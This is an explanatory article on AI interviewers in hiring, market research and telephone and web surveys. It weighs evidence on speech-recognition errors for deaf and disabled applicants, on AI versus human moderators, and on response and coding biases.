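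How much the mistake hurts the applicant depends on the scoring method. In HireVue's weighted sum, it changes two of the thousands of word entries, along with the numbers from RoBERTa, and the score might barely change. An LLM asked to judge the applicant's honesty would be more likely to detect the false promise and lower the score. A model that understands language better can therefore be more vulnerable to this kind of mistake, though it may also spot some errors from the context.

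Most single errors probably do little harm, but the danger grows when there are many of them.

### Error rates by group

Deaf speakers often differ from hearing speakers in rhythm, articulation and intonation, and developers train most commercial speech recognisers on fluent speech from people without disabilities. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a study of captioning for conversations between deaf and hearing people, adds that recognisers may drop small words or invent phrases.

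The complaint's only error figures for deaf speech come from a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues. According to the ACLU's account of the study, several speech recognisers did ten times worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got half the words wrong on average.

The most relevant figures on accents come from a seller of hiring software. Natalie Sheard, an Australian legal scholar, cites them in a study based on interviews with 18 recruitment and personnel professionals, 13 of whom had used AI hiring systems. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the seller reported higher error rates for non-native English speakers than for speakers in the US. Only 6 percent of the applicants in its training data came from Australia or New Zealand.

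The best-known figures on race come from an older paper, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), which the ACLU cites. Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested newer systems, including models from OpenAI and Google, on people with dysarthria, which is slurred or slow speech caused by poor muscle control.

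| Speakers | Word error rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf and hard of hearing, 2024 | About 50% | About 5% for other speakers (implied by "ten times") |
| Non-native English speakers, seller's own test | 12–22% | Under 10% for speakers in the US |
| Black Americans, 2020 | 35% | 19% for white Americans |
| Mild dysarthria, 2025 | 1–8% | |
| Moderate dysarthria, 2025 | 18–24% | |
| A harder group with dysarthria, Whisper only, 2025 | 53% | |

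The rows come from different recordings and recognisers, so they can't be used to rank the groups. The racial gap in error rates may have narrowed in some settings. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (November 2025) still reported far more errors for Black speakers, but *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found no significant difference by race when 83 adults gave voice commands. In the same study, speakers with dementia had error rates about 14 percentage points higher than those without cognitive impairment.

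Interviews may be harder for speech recognisers than many of these tests because applicants speak spontaneously. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) adapted Whisper to dysarthric speech and reduced the average error rate to 10.7 percent, but errors increased with the severity of the impairment, especially in spontaneous speech. For some utterances, the recogniser added so many words that the error rate exceeded 100 percent.

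### Do the errors change scores?

The strongest evidence against the ACLU's argument comes from Hickman, Langer and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, using one human method and four automatic ones, then trained scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial recognisers were less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the speaker's first language. But these differences didn't produce meaningful bias in the scores. The models agreed with human ratings about equally well across groups, and the gaps between groups' average scores hardly changed.

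This is good evidence that moderate transcription errors often have little effect on scores. It probably doesn't extend to a speaker whose transcript is half wrong, and the study did not compare deaf applicants with hearing ones. The models also learned from the same kind of transcript they later scored, which may have made them less sensitive to its errors.

Tests of actual products are scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) announced a reporting project on how hiring software handles accents and speech impairments, but no results seem to have followed. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, told Axios that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related skills. His statement describes what the scorer is meant to measure, but doesn't show that the transcript records what a deaf candidate said.

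If D.K.'s account is right, her experience with the script-checking software is more direct evidence of how well speech recognition handles her voice. But that software was Intuit's, and nothing public shows that it used the same speech recogniser as HireVue.

### Small groups inside good averages

Suppose 10,000 people take an AI-scored interview and 40 percent would pass if the transcripts were perfect. Twenty of them are deaf and speak with a deaf accent. Eight of those 20 should pass, but transcription errors cut the number to one. The overall pass rate falls only from 40 percent to 39.93 percent. If half of all the applicants and half of the deaf applicants are women, the impact ratio between men and women barely changes, so an audit by sex would not reveal that seven of the eight qualified deaf applicants had failed.

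HireVue trains its models to reduce score gaps by sex, race and age, but not by disability. Employers would struggle to check for a disability gap themselves, because US law generally bars them from asking about disabilities before making a job offer. Most also have too few deaf applicants for a reliable comparison.

An average for deaf or disabled people can hide just as much variation. In the dysarthria benchmark, Whisper got an average of 18 percent of words wrong for speakers with moderate impairment, but the standard deviation was 25 points. It must have transcribed many sentences almost perfectly and gotten others mostly wrong. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* points out that disabilities vary so much that a model may never have learned from anyone like a particular applicant.

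The choice of recogniser matters too. In a test of whispered speech in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), several hosted recognisers left out 26 to 32 percent of the words, while the others left out at most 3 percent. The recognisers did not divide so clearly on a second set of recordings, from 107 speakers, so a good result with one set of voices is weak evidence of how a recogniser will perform with another. The paper also reports how many speakers had an error rate of 20 percent or more, which is more useful to an employer than the average alone.

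A seller could test for harm to deaf applicants without any employer's data. It could pay deaf volunteers to record answers, have people transcribe the answers accurately, and score both the human and the automatic transcripts. Any difference between a volunteer's two scores would come from speech recognition.

### Accommodation in practice

An accommodation is a change to the application process that gives a disabled applicant a fair chance to show their ability. A deaf applicant may need one accommodation to understand the questions and another to have their answers understood.

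The questions are easy to make accessible to deaf applicants. In a one-way interview, every applicant hears the same recordings, so the employer needs to caption them accurately only once. A live AI interviewer already has each question as text, which it can show on the screen.

Spoken answers are harder to accommodate than questions. HireVue says on its help page that candidates can request extra time in most interview types, unless the employer turns this off. Extra time helps someone reading captions, but it doesn't make the speech recogniser more accurate. An applicant could type the answers instead, or a person could rate the recording with an accurate human transcript. HireVue recommends that people, not software, decide what each candidate needs. Some of its customers ask questions in sign language and accept signed answers, in interviews that the software does not score.

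Training a speech recogniser on one person's voice can also work. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), a standard version of Whisper got 49 percent of one man's words wrong. After training on 765 of his sentences, a larger version got only about 5 percent of characters wrong. Providing that many sentences could be worthwhile for software someone uses every day, but it is far too much to ask of an applicant for a single interview.

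Applicants also need to know what they can ask for. D.K.'s invitation gave a contact for technical support but didn't mention accommodations, and she knew how to request captions only because she already worked there. She didn't ask for a sign language interpreter because, in her experience, Intuit's interpreters struggled with tax terms. She was also afraid that asking to skip the HireVue interview would hurt her chances. An employer could inform applicants by listing the alternatives in every invitation, and could reduce that fear by keeping the applicant's choice from whoever rates the answers, as far as the format allows.

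Human raters can also mark down a deaf accent or a long pause, so replacing the software with a person isn't enough without instructions on what to ignore. For an internal candidate, employers can also consider past performance. According to the ACLU, D.K. had five seasons of performance records at Intuit and received a bonus in every one.

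## AI interviewers in market research and user research

Companies use research interviews to learn how people shop, what they think of a brand or where they get stuck in an app. The last of these is user research, the study of how people use a product, often while it is still a prototype. Participants are paid and do not pass or fail. The company gets a record of what they said and a report on the themes in it.

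Research participants have less reason than job applicants to polish their answers because they aren't competing for a job, though payment gives some of them a reason to lie about who they are. A wrong score can keep an applicant from getting a job, whereas a wrong theme in research may lead the company to fix the wrong thing, and the participant never hears about it.

### From discussion guide to report

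Suppose a company wants to know how runners decide that it's time to replace their shoes.

Researchers begin with a discussion guide, which lists the questions and the order of topics. Software can draft the guide. In Anthropic Interviewer, a tool Anthropic built for its own studies, the researchers set the goals, Claude drafts the guide and the researchers revise it, according to Anthropic. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives researchers tighter control. They can fix the wording of the main questions so that every participant gets the same ones, and add examples of follow-ups.

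The guide is the first possible source of error. "When did the cushioning start to feel flat?" is a leading question because it assumes that cushioning was the reason. A human moderator who had heard three runners talk about torn uppers would probably drop the question, but software with a fixed guide will ask it of all 500 participants.

Researchers can test AI interviewers on simulated participants first. In *InterviewPlayground*, simulated studies predicted how five AI interviewers would perform with real people, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures, including the number of leading questions. The simulated participants were less realistic in how they expressed discomfort. They told the interviewer they didn't want to discuss something, and it moved on. Real participants more often reported the question or left a note afterwards, so their discomfort was less visible in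 the conversation.

An AI interviewer has to decide when to stop asking follow-up questions. Suppose a runner explains a purchase by saying, "My knee was playing up, and anyway they were on sale." If the software moves on too early, the interview misses the details about the knee, but if it continues too long, it repeats the same question in new words. On the platform that Gårdhus and colleagues built, the software checks whether the participant is refusing to answer and whether it has asked enough follow-ups. Repetition was the most common fault in the worst-rated interviews in *InterviewPlayground*, where one participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question".

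All five interviewers in that study ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the differences between them came from their design. The one that drew out the most relevant material asked a specific question about every subtopic, asked for more detail when an answer was thin, and made clear when it was changing the subject.

After the interviews, software reads the transcripts, assigns themes such as "price", counts them and picks quotations. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which AI reached 71 percent consistency with people when drawing themes from interview material. The mismatch is sizeable, but human analysts also disagree with one another, so the figure doesn't show how many of the AI's themes were wrong.

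A summary is much harder to check if nobody keeps the conversation. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had a customised version of ChatGPT interview software professionals and students in Brazil for 10 to 15 minutes. The participants sent back an AI-written summary, and the researchers did not systematically collect the conversations. Of the 66 summaries, 61 had the expected format. Two described an interview about restructuring code, although the participant's questionnaire named one about project management. The researchers could spot that mismatch, but they had no way to spot a summary that covered the right topic and left out the participant's main point. They say they did not measure accuracy.

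The shoe company could do better at little cost by having a person read 50 randomly chosen transcripts and assign themes before seeing the report. If the report attributes 40 percent of replacements to price and the reader finds only 10 cases in 50, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company would then need to find out whether the software is over-counting or its definition of "price" differs from the reader's.

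### AI and human interviewers compared

The most careful comparison in this area is a University of Copenhagen experiment, reported in *Can AI interview?* in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned students to a typed interview about getting help with their studies, led either by software or by one of two people with some interview training but no great expertise. The software and the human interviewers used the same guide and chat window, and students knew which kind of interviewer they had. No seller took part, and the researchers ran their own software on a small open model, much weaker than the models in most commercial products. They analysed 41 interviews.

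| Average per interview | Human interviewer (21) | AI interviewer (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Characters the student typed | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| Characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 39 | 3 |
| Specificity of answers, 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Relevance of answers, 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The typical interview lasted about 28 or 29 minutes with either a human or an AI interviewer, so the software collected more text mainly because it didn't need time to read and type. A spoken interview would remove much of that advantage. The number of questions also depended on the guide's limit of 44, which seven of the 20 AI interviews reached.

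The quality ratings have two limitations. Two coders rated a sample of answers without knowing whether a person or the software had asked the questions. They gave nearly every answer the top mark for relevance, so that scale could only identify answers that were off topic. The experiment was also too small to rule out that human interviewers got answers rated up to 0.7 points higher for specificity. Five students, all interviewed by the software, used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all. They may have felt less awkward refusing to answer a machine, or they may have tired of its follow-ups.

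The researchers also excluded all four AI interviews from the first day, when the software repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. Excluding them is reasonable in an experiment on what a working system can do, but a buyer would have paid for them too.

Glaut's *AI Moderated Research on Research* describes a study by Patrick Duong and Billy Sung of Curtin University, run through a research programme of Glaut, which sells an AI interviewer. They randomly assigned 60 people to talk about fast fashion with an AI interviewer (32) or a human one (28), and recorded their faces, heart rate and skin conductance. Participants felt more connected to the human interviewers (an average rating of 5.83 against 4.64). Facial-expression software detected joy 18 percent of the time with a human interviewer and 6 percent with the AI. Ratings of trust and of willingness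 to disclose sensitive information did not differ significantly.

Glaut's study can't support its conclusion that its kind of interview delivers equivalent results without the cost of a human moderator. The human interviewers read out questions that the AI had written, so they couldn't choose what to ask next, which is what a good moderator contributes. The study therefore tested whether people mind who reads the question. Willingness to disclose was also self-reported, which doesn't show what participants actually disclosed, and a study of this size would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

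In Quirk's, a market-research trade magazine, staff of the consultancy ADM Insights and Strategy reported the opposite result from a comparison in which human moderators could work as they normally do. They compared 34 video interviews about trust in brands. Two commercial AI interviewers, which they do not name, conducted some, and five trained social scientists conducted the rest. All the participants described themselves as Afro-descendant or Latine, and some spoke Spanish. The software often took a pause for the end of an answer and moved on. When participants asked it to repeat a question, it often ignored them or used the same words again. Some participants rolled their eyes, turned away or asked to stop. The human moderators got more detailed answers and more stories.

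Some of these faults, such as misreading a pause, are easy to recognise and probably easy to reduce. The claim about culture is harder to judge because the study had no white participants, who might have found the software just as irritating. The analyst who coded the transcripts didn't know that the study was a comparison, which reduces the risk of bias. But the consultancy's staff make their living from the kind of research they found superior, so they have about as much at stake as Glaut does.

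Nielsen Norman Group, a user research consultancy, tried two tools, Marvin and UserFlix. According to thehuman2ai's *AI-moderated interviews in UX research* (2026), it recommends using AI interviewers for product feedback, screening recruits, interviews in several languages and studies where consistency matters more than depth. The tools responded poorly to unexpected revelations. The study had ten participants, all research professionals, according to thehuman2ai's *NN/g publishes AI interviewer study results* (2026). Professionals notice faults that ordinary customers would ignore, but they also know what makes an answer useful, so their interviews may have gone unusually well. Rey's *Can AI moderate?* reports that participants in a comparison by Zeldis Research, another research firm, also thought AI moderation gathered basic information well but lacked depth.

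These results are mostly consistent. Software performs about as well as lightly trained interviewers in a typed chat, but worse than experts in a conversation where timing and tone matter. The commercial tools were also compared with more skilled interviewers, so the Copenhagen result is not evidence that those tools would match a good moderator.

Sellers also claim that people tell software things they would hide from a person. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The absence of human can sometimes be a feature, not a bug*, profiles the AI interviewing company Outset, valued at $800 million, on that theme. Tirumala and colleagues found some support for the claim in their review. They recommend AI interviewers for subjects such as money and sexuality, but only where follow-ups are not pivotal and emotion is not central. Conversations about racism are also sensitive, but they depend on follow-ups and emotion.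 In the *Quirk's* interviews, the software accepted accounts of racism without acknowledging their weight, and people withdrew. Neither the Curtin nor the Copenhagen study found that people opened up more to software. A direct test would have software and human interviewers ask about something the researchers can verify, such as how much a customer spent last month, and compare the errors in the answers.

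### Why more words may not be better evidence

Many studies of AI interviewers report how much people said because software can easily count words, but word counts can be misleading. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews on Glaut's platform in which people spoke, typed or chose between the two. Those who spoke used 236 percent more words than those who typed, but their answers received only 28 percent more theme codes, the labels that analysts attach to each idea. The extra ideas are still worth having, especially if processing the extra words costs nothing, but word count greatly overstates the benefit of speaking.

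*What Makes a Good Response?* tested how well an answer's length predicts whether it contributed to the researchers' findings, which is a better measure of quality than length. It covers 16,940 answers from 343 interviews in 14 completed research projects. An LLM compared each answer with the published findings and rated how likely it was to have contributed. Relevance to one of the project's main questions was by far the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.54, followed by explaining why something mattered to the person, at 0.14. Length had a coefficient of only 0.05, and clarity's was close to zero.

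The comparison somewhat understates the effect of length, because long answers are likely to contain more relevant and specific material, and the model attributes the benefit of that material to relevance and specificity. The same LLM rated both relevance and contribution, which may exaggerate the link between them. Even so, an extra hundred words that add nothing new seem to contribute very little.

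In the Copenhagen study, the software collected 65 percent more text, but the researchers rated relevance to the question asked, and a relevant answer can still be useless to the study. If a follow-up asks a student which floor of the library she was on, "the second" is a fully relevant reply. The researchers suggest that rating answers against the goal of each question might show a larger difference. *InterviewPlayground* uses a measure closer to what a buyer needs, multiplying the length of each answer by its relevance to the research question.

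### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever, since the largest earlier ones it found had about 60,000 participants. The company uses Anthropic Interviewer for its own research and does not sell it.

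Everyone got the same set questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude sorted the interviews into categories and picked out quotations, and people checked the quotations for identifying details. The largest group, 19 percent, most wanted AI to help them do better work. Eighty-one percent said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted.

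With so many people, sampling error is negligible, at about 0.3 percentage points for the 19 percent. More interviews would not reduce the remaining errors, two of which Anthropic names. The participants were active users who already found Claude worth using, and the interview asked for positive visions before it asked for worries. People who dislike talking to AI may also have ignored the invitation because the interviewer was an AI.

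Anthropic defends one of its main findings against the second problem. People who valued a benefit of AI were more likely to fear the matching harm. For example, those who valued emotional support were three times as likely to worry about dependence. Anthropic argues that if the order of the questions had caused this link, it should be about equally strong for every topic, but people were between 1.6 and 3.0 times as likely to fear the matching harm, depending on the topic. This variation shows that order isn't the whole explanation. Measuring how much of the link remains without the effect of order would require asking half the participants about their worries first.

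Classification is another source of error. Claude classified 6.1 percent of people as having received emotional support from AI. If it had wrongly included 2 percent of the interviews that didn't belong in that category, nearly a third of the category would be mistakes, and another 80,000 interviews wouldn't reduce that share. The results also depend on how categories are defined. Anthropic reports that 27 percent of people worried about unreliable AI, and later in the same article that 37 percent mentioned unreliability as a harm. The lower figure comes from answers to the question about worries, while the higher one counts people who discussed it anywhere in the interview. Both can be correct, but they give different impressions of how common the worry is.

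A large sample can also include very small groups. Anthropic reports about 23,000 participants in North America, but its figure for Central Asia, rounded to the nearest thousand, is zero, so the percentages for that region are probably based on a few hundred people.

The follow-ups seem to have changed what people said. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the software asked what this would make possible for them, some said they wanted more time with their families. Anthropic treats the later answer as the underlying one. It may be, but asking what lies behind a wish encourages people to give a loftier reason than, say, disliking e-mail. A human interviewer could also influence answers this way, but could not ask tens of thousands of people the same question in the same words.

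Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), interview researchers at Penn State, object to the whole approach in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*. They argue that AI interviewers can generate qualitative data but can't conduct qualitative inquiry. What people tell a human interviewer depends partly on the interviewer's background. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to a person who did too. Good interviewers also reflect on how their own background shapes the conversation and publish those reflections so that readers can allow for them. The researchers argue that software has no life to share or reflect on, yet isn't neutral, because it picks up stereotypes from its training data.

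The reply has mostly been about scale. A reader, Fadi Najadat, agreed with much of the article in a comment but asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews in dozens of languages, which human interviewers could hardly conduct. Cotter and colleagues accept that AI tools can support social science, but they object to treating 80,000 transcripts as 80,000 encounters.

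The disagreement is about where understanding comes from. AI interviews can't supply it if it arises between two people during the interview, but transcripts may be enough if a researcher can reach it afterwards by reading what people said. That works only if somebody reads the transcripts, and in a study of this size a person can read only a small fraction. The objection matters little to the shoe company, which can learn that shoes wear out at the heel without sharing a runner's inner life. It matters much more to a charity that wants to know what it is like to be in debt. Researchers can also measure signs of some of what Cotter and colleagues value. *What Makes a Good Response?* rated how far answers conveyed personal significance, and a study could use that rating to test whether people give fewer such answers to software than to a person with a background like their own.

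### Who is answering

All of this assumes participants are who they say they are. Paid online studies attract impostors, who invent a job or habit to qualify. These studies also attract professional participants, who take part in many studies and learn which answers pass the screening questions. Professionals may be honest, but they are practised at telling researchers what sounds useful. Anyone can now also have a chatbot write their answers. Neuss (2026), in *Bots, deepfakes and fake identities are sabotaging user research*, warns of all these kinds of impostor.

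Fraud does the most damage when a study needs participants who are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of a panel of paid participants buy equipment for hospitals, and that 3 percent of the rest will claim to if a study pays well. About three-quarters of those who pass the screening question will then be impostors. The same 3 percent would hardly matter in a study of coffee drinkers, because most of the panel qualifies. Companies also pay the most for interviews with rare specialists.

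Reading the transcripts may not reveal AI-written answers. In *InterviewPlayground*, three people with experience of qualitative research rated the realism of 100 excerpts, half from real participants and half from an LLM playing a participant. On a four-point scale, the real excerpts averaged 3.34 and the LLM's 3.51, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters might have distinguished them better if they had been trying to spot fakes. Typed interviews are the easiest to fake because participants can paste in answers, and 55 percent of people in Valli's study said they would rather type. The Copenhagen researchers avoided the problem by seating students in the room next door, but doing this would defeat the purpose of most commercial studies.

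Listen Labs recruits participants as well as interviewing them, so it has to check their quality itself. In *Is an AI Moderator Better Than a Human Researcher?*, its head of growth, Rao, says that tools called Quality Guard and Emotional Intelligence maintain "enterprise-grade data quality" and capture emotion from voice, words and fleeting facial expressions. The claim about facial expressions deserves caution, since HireVue stopped analysing faces because doing so added almost nothing to its predictions.

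No outside test of these checks appears to have been published. *InterviewPlayground* comes closest because it recruited its 450 participants through Listen Labs. But two of its six authors work at Listen Labs, and the researchers set out to evaluate interviewers, not to count impostors. They also wrote their own screening questions and ran the interviews in their own software.

A buyer could run such a test without the seller's help. It could take 200 of its own customers whose purchases its records confirm, and add 20 people paid to lie about their purchases and 20 who let a chatbot answer for them. It would then count how many of the 40 and how many of the 200 the platform removes. The second count matters because a system that looks for hesitant or scripted speech could easily reject real customers who are nervous, stammer, or are speaking a second language.

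## AI interviewers in telephone surveys and customer feedback

Companies now also use AI interviewers to survey customers after a repair or a delivery. These companies usually want a number they can compare with last month's, such as the share of customers who were satisfied, whereas a company that interviews runners about their shoes wants reasons in their own words. The software phones or messages a customer, asks set questions, records each answer as a code, and asks for more detail when a question is open-ended.

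*AI Voice Agents for Public Surveys* (Sandeep, 2026), an article on the site of the seller Dograh, describes agents that call residents for public bodies, speak the resident's language and produce satisfaction scores without a human phone bank. The survey firm GeoPoll calls the practice "AI enumeration", a term borrowed from field surveys. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a demonstration of one such interviewer, Charlotte, whose voice made listening noises but was clearly artificial. Others are more convincing, and according to *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing* (Marlar and Leon), a person can now complete a whole interview without realising it was with software, unless someone tells them.

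The older way to automate these calls is interactive voice response (IVR), in which a recording asks the questions and people usually answer by pressing keys. Researchers often have to reword their questions to suit the keypad. Tirumala and colleagues cite a survey in which a question about gender had to become instructions to press one, two or three. Respondents usually can't ask for clarification or correct an earlier answer. Web forms let people reread questions and take their time, but ordinary ones can't ask what a vague answer means. An AI interviewer can read out the original wording, repeat it and ask people to clarify their answers.

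This flexibility brings a new source of error, because an AI interviewer has to interpret what it hears, whereas pressing 1 on a keypad always produces the same record. Marlar and Leon give the example of someone who, when asked if they were happy for most of yesterday, says that work was difficult but the evening was better. The software might record a yes or ask again, and it might treat the next person's identical answer differently. Human interviewers are also inconsistent in this way, though they probably make different mistakes.

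### A 123-question survey by telephone

Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested an AI interviewer on a probability panel run by SSRS, an American survey firm. A probability panel is a standing group of people recruited by drawing addresses or phone numbers at random, so almost everyone in the country had a chance of being invited, whereas people sign themselves up for most other online panels. Members of a probability panel have still agreed to take surveys for money, so they are easier to interview than strangers or customers.

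The researchers, some of whom work for VKL Research, which built the interviewer, picked 104 panel members who had chosen to take surveys by phone. The software called them over three days in March 2025 and again over three days in April. It began each interview by saying that it was an AI and that the panel member could end the call. The questions came from SSRS's regular survey, which covers many topics. In April, the software randomly chose either a version with 123 questions, which took about half an hour, or a version with 46 of those questions.

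| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first question, of those who picked up | 42% | 59% |
| Finished, of those who answered the first question | 32% | 73% |
| Finished, of those who picked up | about 13% | 43% |
| Rated the survey neutral or better at the end | 75% | 86% |

In April, 70 of the 104 people picked up, 29 of them hung up during the introduction, and 30 finished.

VKL fixed several faults between the two waves. In March, if someone answered "liberal" when the options were "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal", the software chose "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. It also stuttered, paused for too long, and sometimes waited for the respondent to speak while the respondent was waiting for it. In April it asked people to clarify ambiguous answers, replied faster, and prompted them when the line went quiet.

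The better voice doesn't account for all of the improvement. The 73 percent combines the long and short versions. The long version is the fairer comparison with March, and only 57 percent finished it. If the two versions had about equal numbers of people, about 90 percent finished the short one. The April calls were also on weekdays instead of a weekend, and the questions were different. The software called the same 104 people both times, so anyone annoyed by the March call could ignore the April one. Perhaps 20 people started the long version, so the gap between 32 percent in March and 57 percent in April could be due to chance.

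The ratings are also limited because the AI interviewer collected them itself, and only from people who finished the interview. Human interviewers called back a few days later and reached 24 people from the April wave. Those who had taken the short version were more positive about the AI, although a check of the recordings found no real difference in how it behaved. Six people said they were more comfortable with the AI than with a human interviewer, compared with none in March.

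Leybzon and colleagues did not have human interviewers ask a comparison group the same questions. Their study shows that software can get through a long, complicated questionnaire, but not whether the answers were accurate or how many more people would have stayed on the line with a human interviewer.

### What the software does well and badly

Tirumala and colleagues, three of whom also work for VKL, reviewed this study alongside two others. The researchers who ran the three studies did not report that the software had invented a question or asked questions in the wrong order. It could follow rules about which question comes next and shuffle the answer options. In a survey of students in Peru, it caught numerical answers outside the possible range. Leybzon and colleagues add that it coped with crying children and traffic noise, and waited while one person looked for a quieter place to talk.

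Transcription errors matter most for open comments. When a question has five possible answers, the software can detect that a garbled transcript matches none of them, but it has no such check on a customer's account of what went wrong with a delivery. Evidence on AI follow-up questions is mixed. In one study in the review, GPT-4's follow-ups drew less in-depth feedback than a fixed list written in advance, while two other studies found that AI follow-ups made answers deeper.

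Some people in the telephone study gave the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them in full. A trained human interviewer would often have ended the survey, but this software had no way to detect this. Sellers also have to decide how closely an answer must match one of the options. If the software keeps asking until the match is exact, people get frustrated and hang up, but if it accepts loose answers, it may record something the person didn't mean.

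### Larger trials in 2026

Survey organisations have since run larger tests but have published few results. NORC's *81st Annual AAPOR Conference*, a page about the research organisation's talks in May 2026, summarises a pilot that compared AI-assisted and traditional telephone interviews on NORC's own probability panel. The 2025 study had no such comparison with human interviewers. The AI-assisted interviews had lower completion rates, though the summary doesn't say how much lower, and people who finished them gave positive feedback.

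Gallup's pilots are much bigger, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages on four continents. They include randomly dialled numbers and people who had agreed to take part. Marlar and Leon report that many US respondents rated the experience positively, but give no response rates. They also point out that US law may not allow an AI interviewer to obtain consent, in which case a person would have to start the call and hand it to the AI, which would reduce the savings.

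A trial in Kenya should eventually show whether people answer an AI interviewer differently from a human one. *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* (Koca, Wanjeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, which is about vaccine uptake and is funded by the Gates Foundation. According to a presentation by Koca, it will randomly assign 800 people to a call from a person or an AI and compare their answers to each question, along with errors and completeness. No results seem to be out yet.

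*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes AI interviewing as still relatively uncommon. It warns that conversational agents make interviews harder to standardise and audit.

These trials involve panel members or the public. None tests a commercial feedback product on a company's own customers, who have a history with the company and usually aren't paid to answer. Sandeep says that consistent scripting gives clean satisfaction data, but a consistent script does not make up for the missing answers of people who hang up. There is little independent evidence about such products, and buyers mostly have to rely on what sellers tell them.

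### Follow-up questions in a web survey

An AI interviewer can also work inside a web survey, replacing the empty comment box with a short chat. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), all at NORC, tested this in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* with about 1,800 American adults from an opt-in online panel. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and work. The researchers randomly assigned people to a survey without follow-ups or to one of two kinds of chatbot, which could ask at most one follow-up per question.

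One chatbot coded each answer immediately and asked the person to confirm the code. If someone typed that groceries were too expensive, it would reply that it took this to be about the cost of living and ask if that was correct. The researchers also had people code a sample of 100 answers to each question.

| Question | Answers the chatbot coded correctly, according to human coders | Chatbot's codes that respondents accepted | Chatbot's codes that human coders accepted |
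|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 72% | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 71% | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 83% | 92% | 78% |

The chatbot did well on simple judgments and moderately well on the rest. More worryingly, respondents accepted nearly every code it suggested, including ones the human coders rejected, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, while the coders used it for 10 to 40 percent of answers. A company that reports "customer-confirmed" reasons for complaints may therefore be reporting the software's guesses. Barari and colleagues suggest letting people choose from several categories instead of asking for a yes or no.

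The other chatbot asked for more detail, or asked people to rephrase an answer that made no sense. Across the two opinion questions, this raised the shares of answers that were specific and that gave reasons by at least 34 percentage points each. The gains were over 60 points for the question about the most important problem and much smaller for the one about the economy. Answers did not become more relevant or complete, and the words people added were much like those everyone else used. The chatbot also followed up on at least 96 percent of answers, so it did little to select the ones that needed it.

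The average chat lasted six minutes with requests for detail and three without follow-ups. Ratings of satisfaction and ease of use fell by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people who dropped out didn't rate the survey. In one of the chatbot groups, 88 people dropped out, compared with 43 in the group without follow-ups. According to the paper's text, this was the group asked to confirm codes, but in its question-by-question analysis only requests for detail increased dropout, by two or three percentage points at the first question. For a customer survey, one request for detail on the most important question is probably worth the extra time and dropouts.

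The survey ran in July 2024 on a model from the GPT-3 family. A current model would probably code answers better, but it might not reduce respondents' tendency to say yes.

### Who answers the call

Fewer people now talk to interviewers of any kind. Pew Research reached a willing respondent in 36 percent of its calls in 1997 and in only 6 percent by 2018, according to Harvard's Ash Center. A low response rate doesn't distort a satisfaction score by itself. The distortion is

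(1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

so it is zero if the people who answer are just as satisfied as those who don't. But when few people respond, even a moderate difference between the two groups passes almost fully into the score.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, of whom 2,000 had a problem with their order. If 90 percent of the customers without a problem and 30 percent of those with one are satisfied, the true satisfaction score is 78 percent. Last year, human interviewers reached a quarter of each group and also got 78 percent. This year an AI interviewer calls, and most customers who had a problem hang up. It completes interviews with 10 percent of the first group (800 people) and 4 percent of the second (80 people). Of these 880 people, 744 are satisfied, so the score is 84.5 percent. The company sees a rise of 6.5 points, although its service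 hasn't changed.

The company can correct the score by weighting the two groups by their real sizes, which it knows from its own records of who had a problem. In this example, weighting brings the score back to 78 percent, which more calls wouldn't do. Weighting works only if the respondents in each group are typical of that group.

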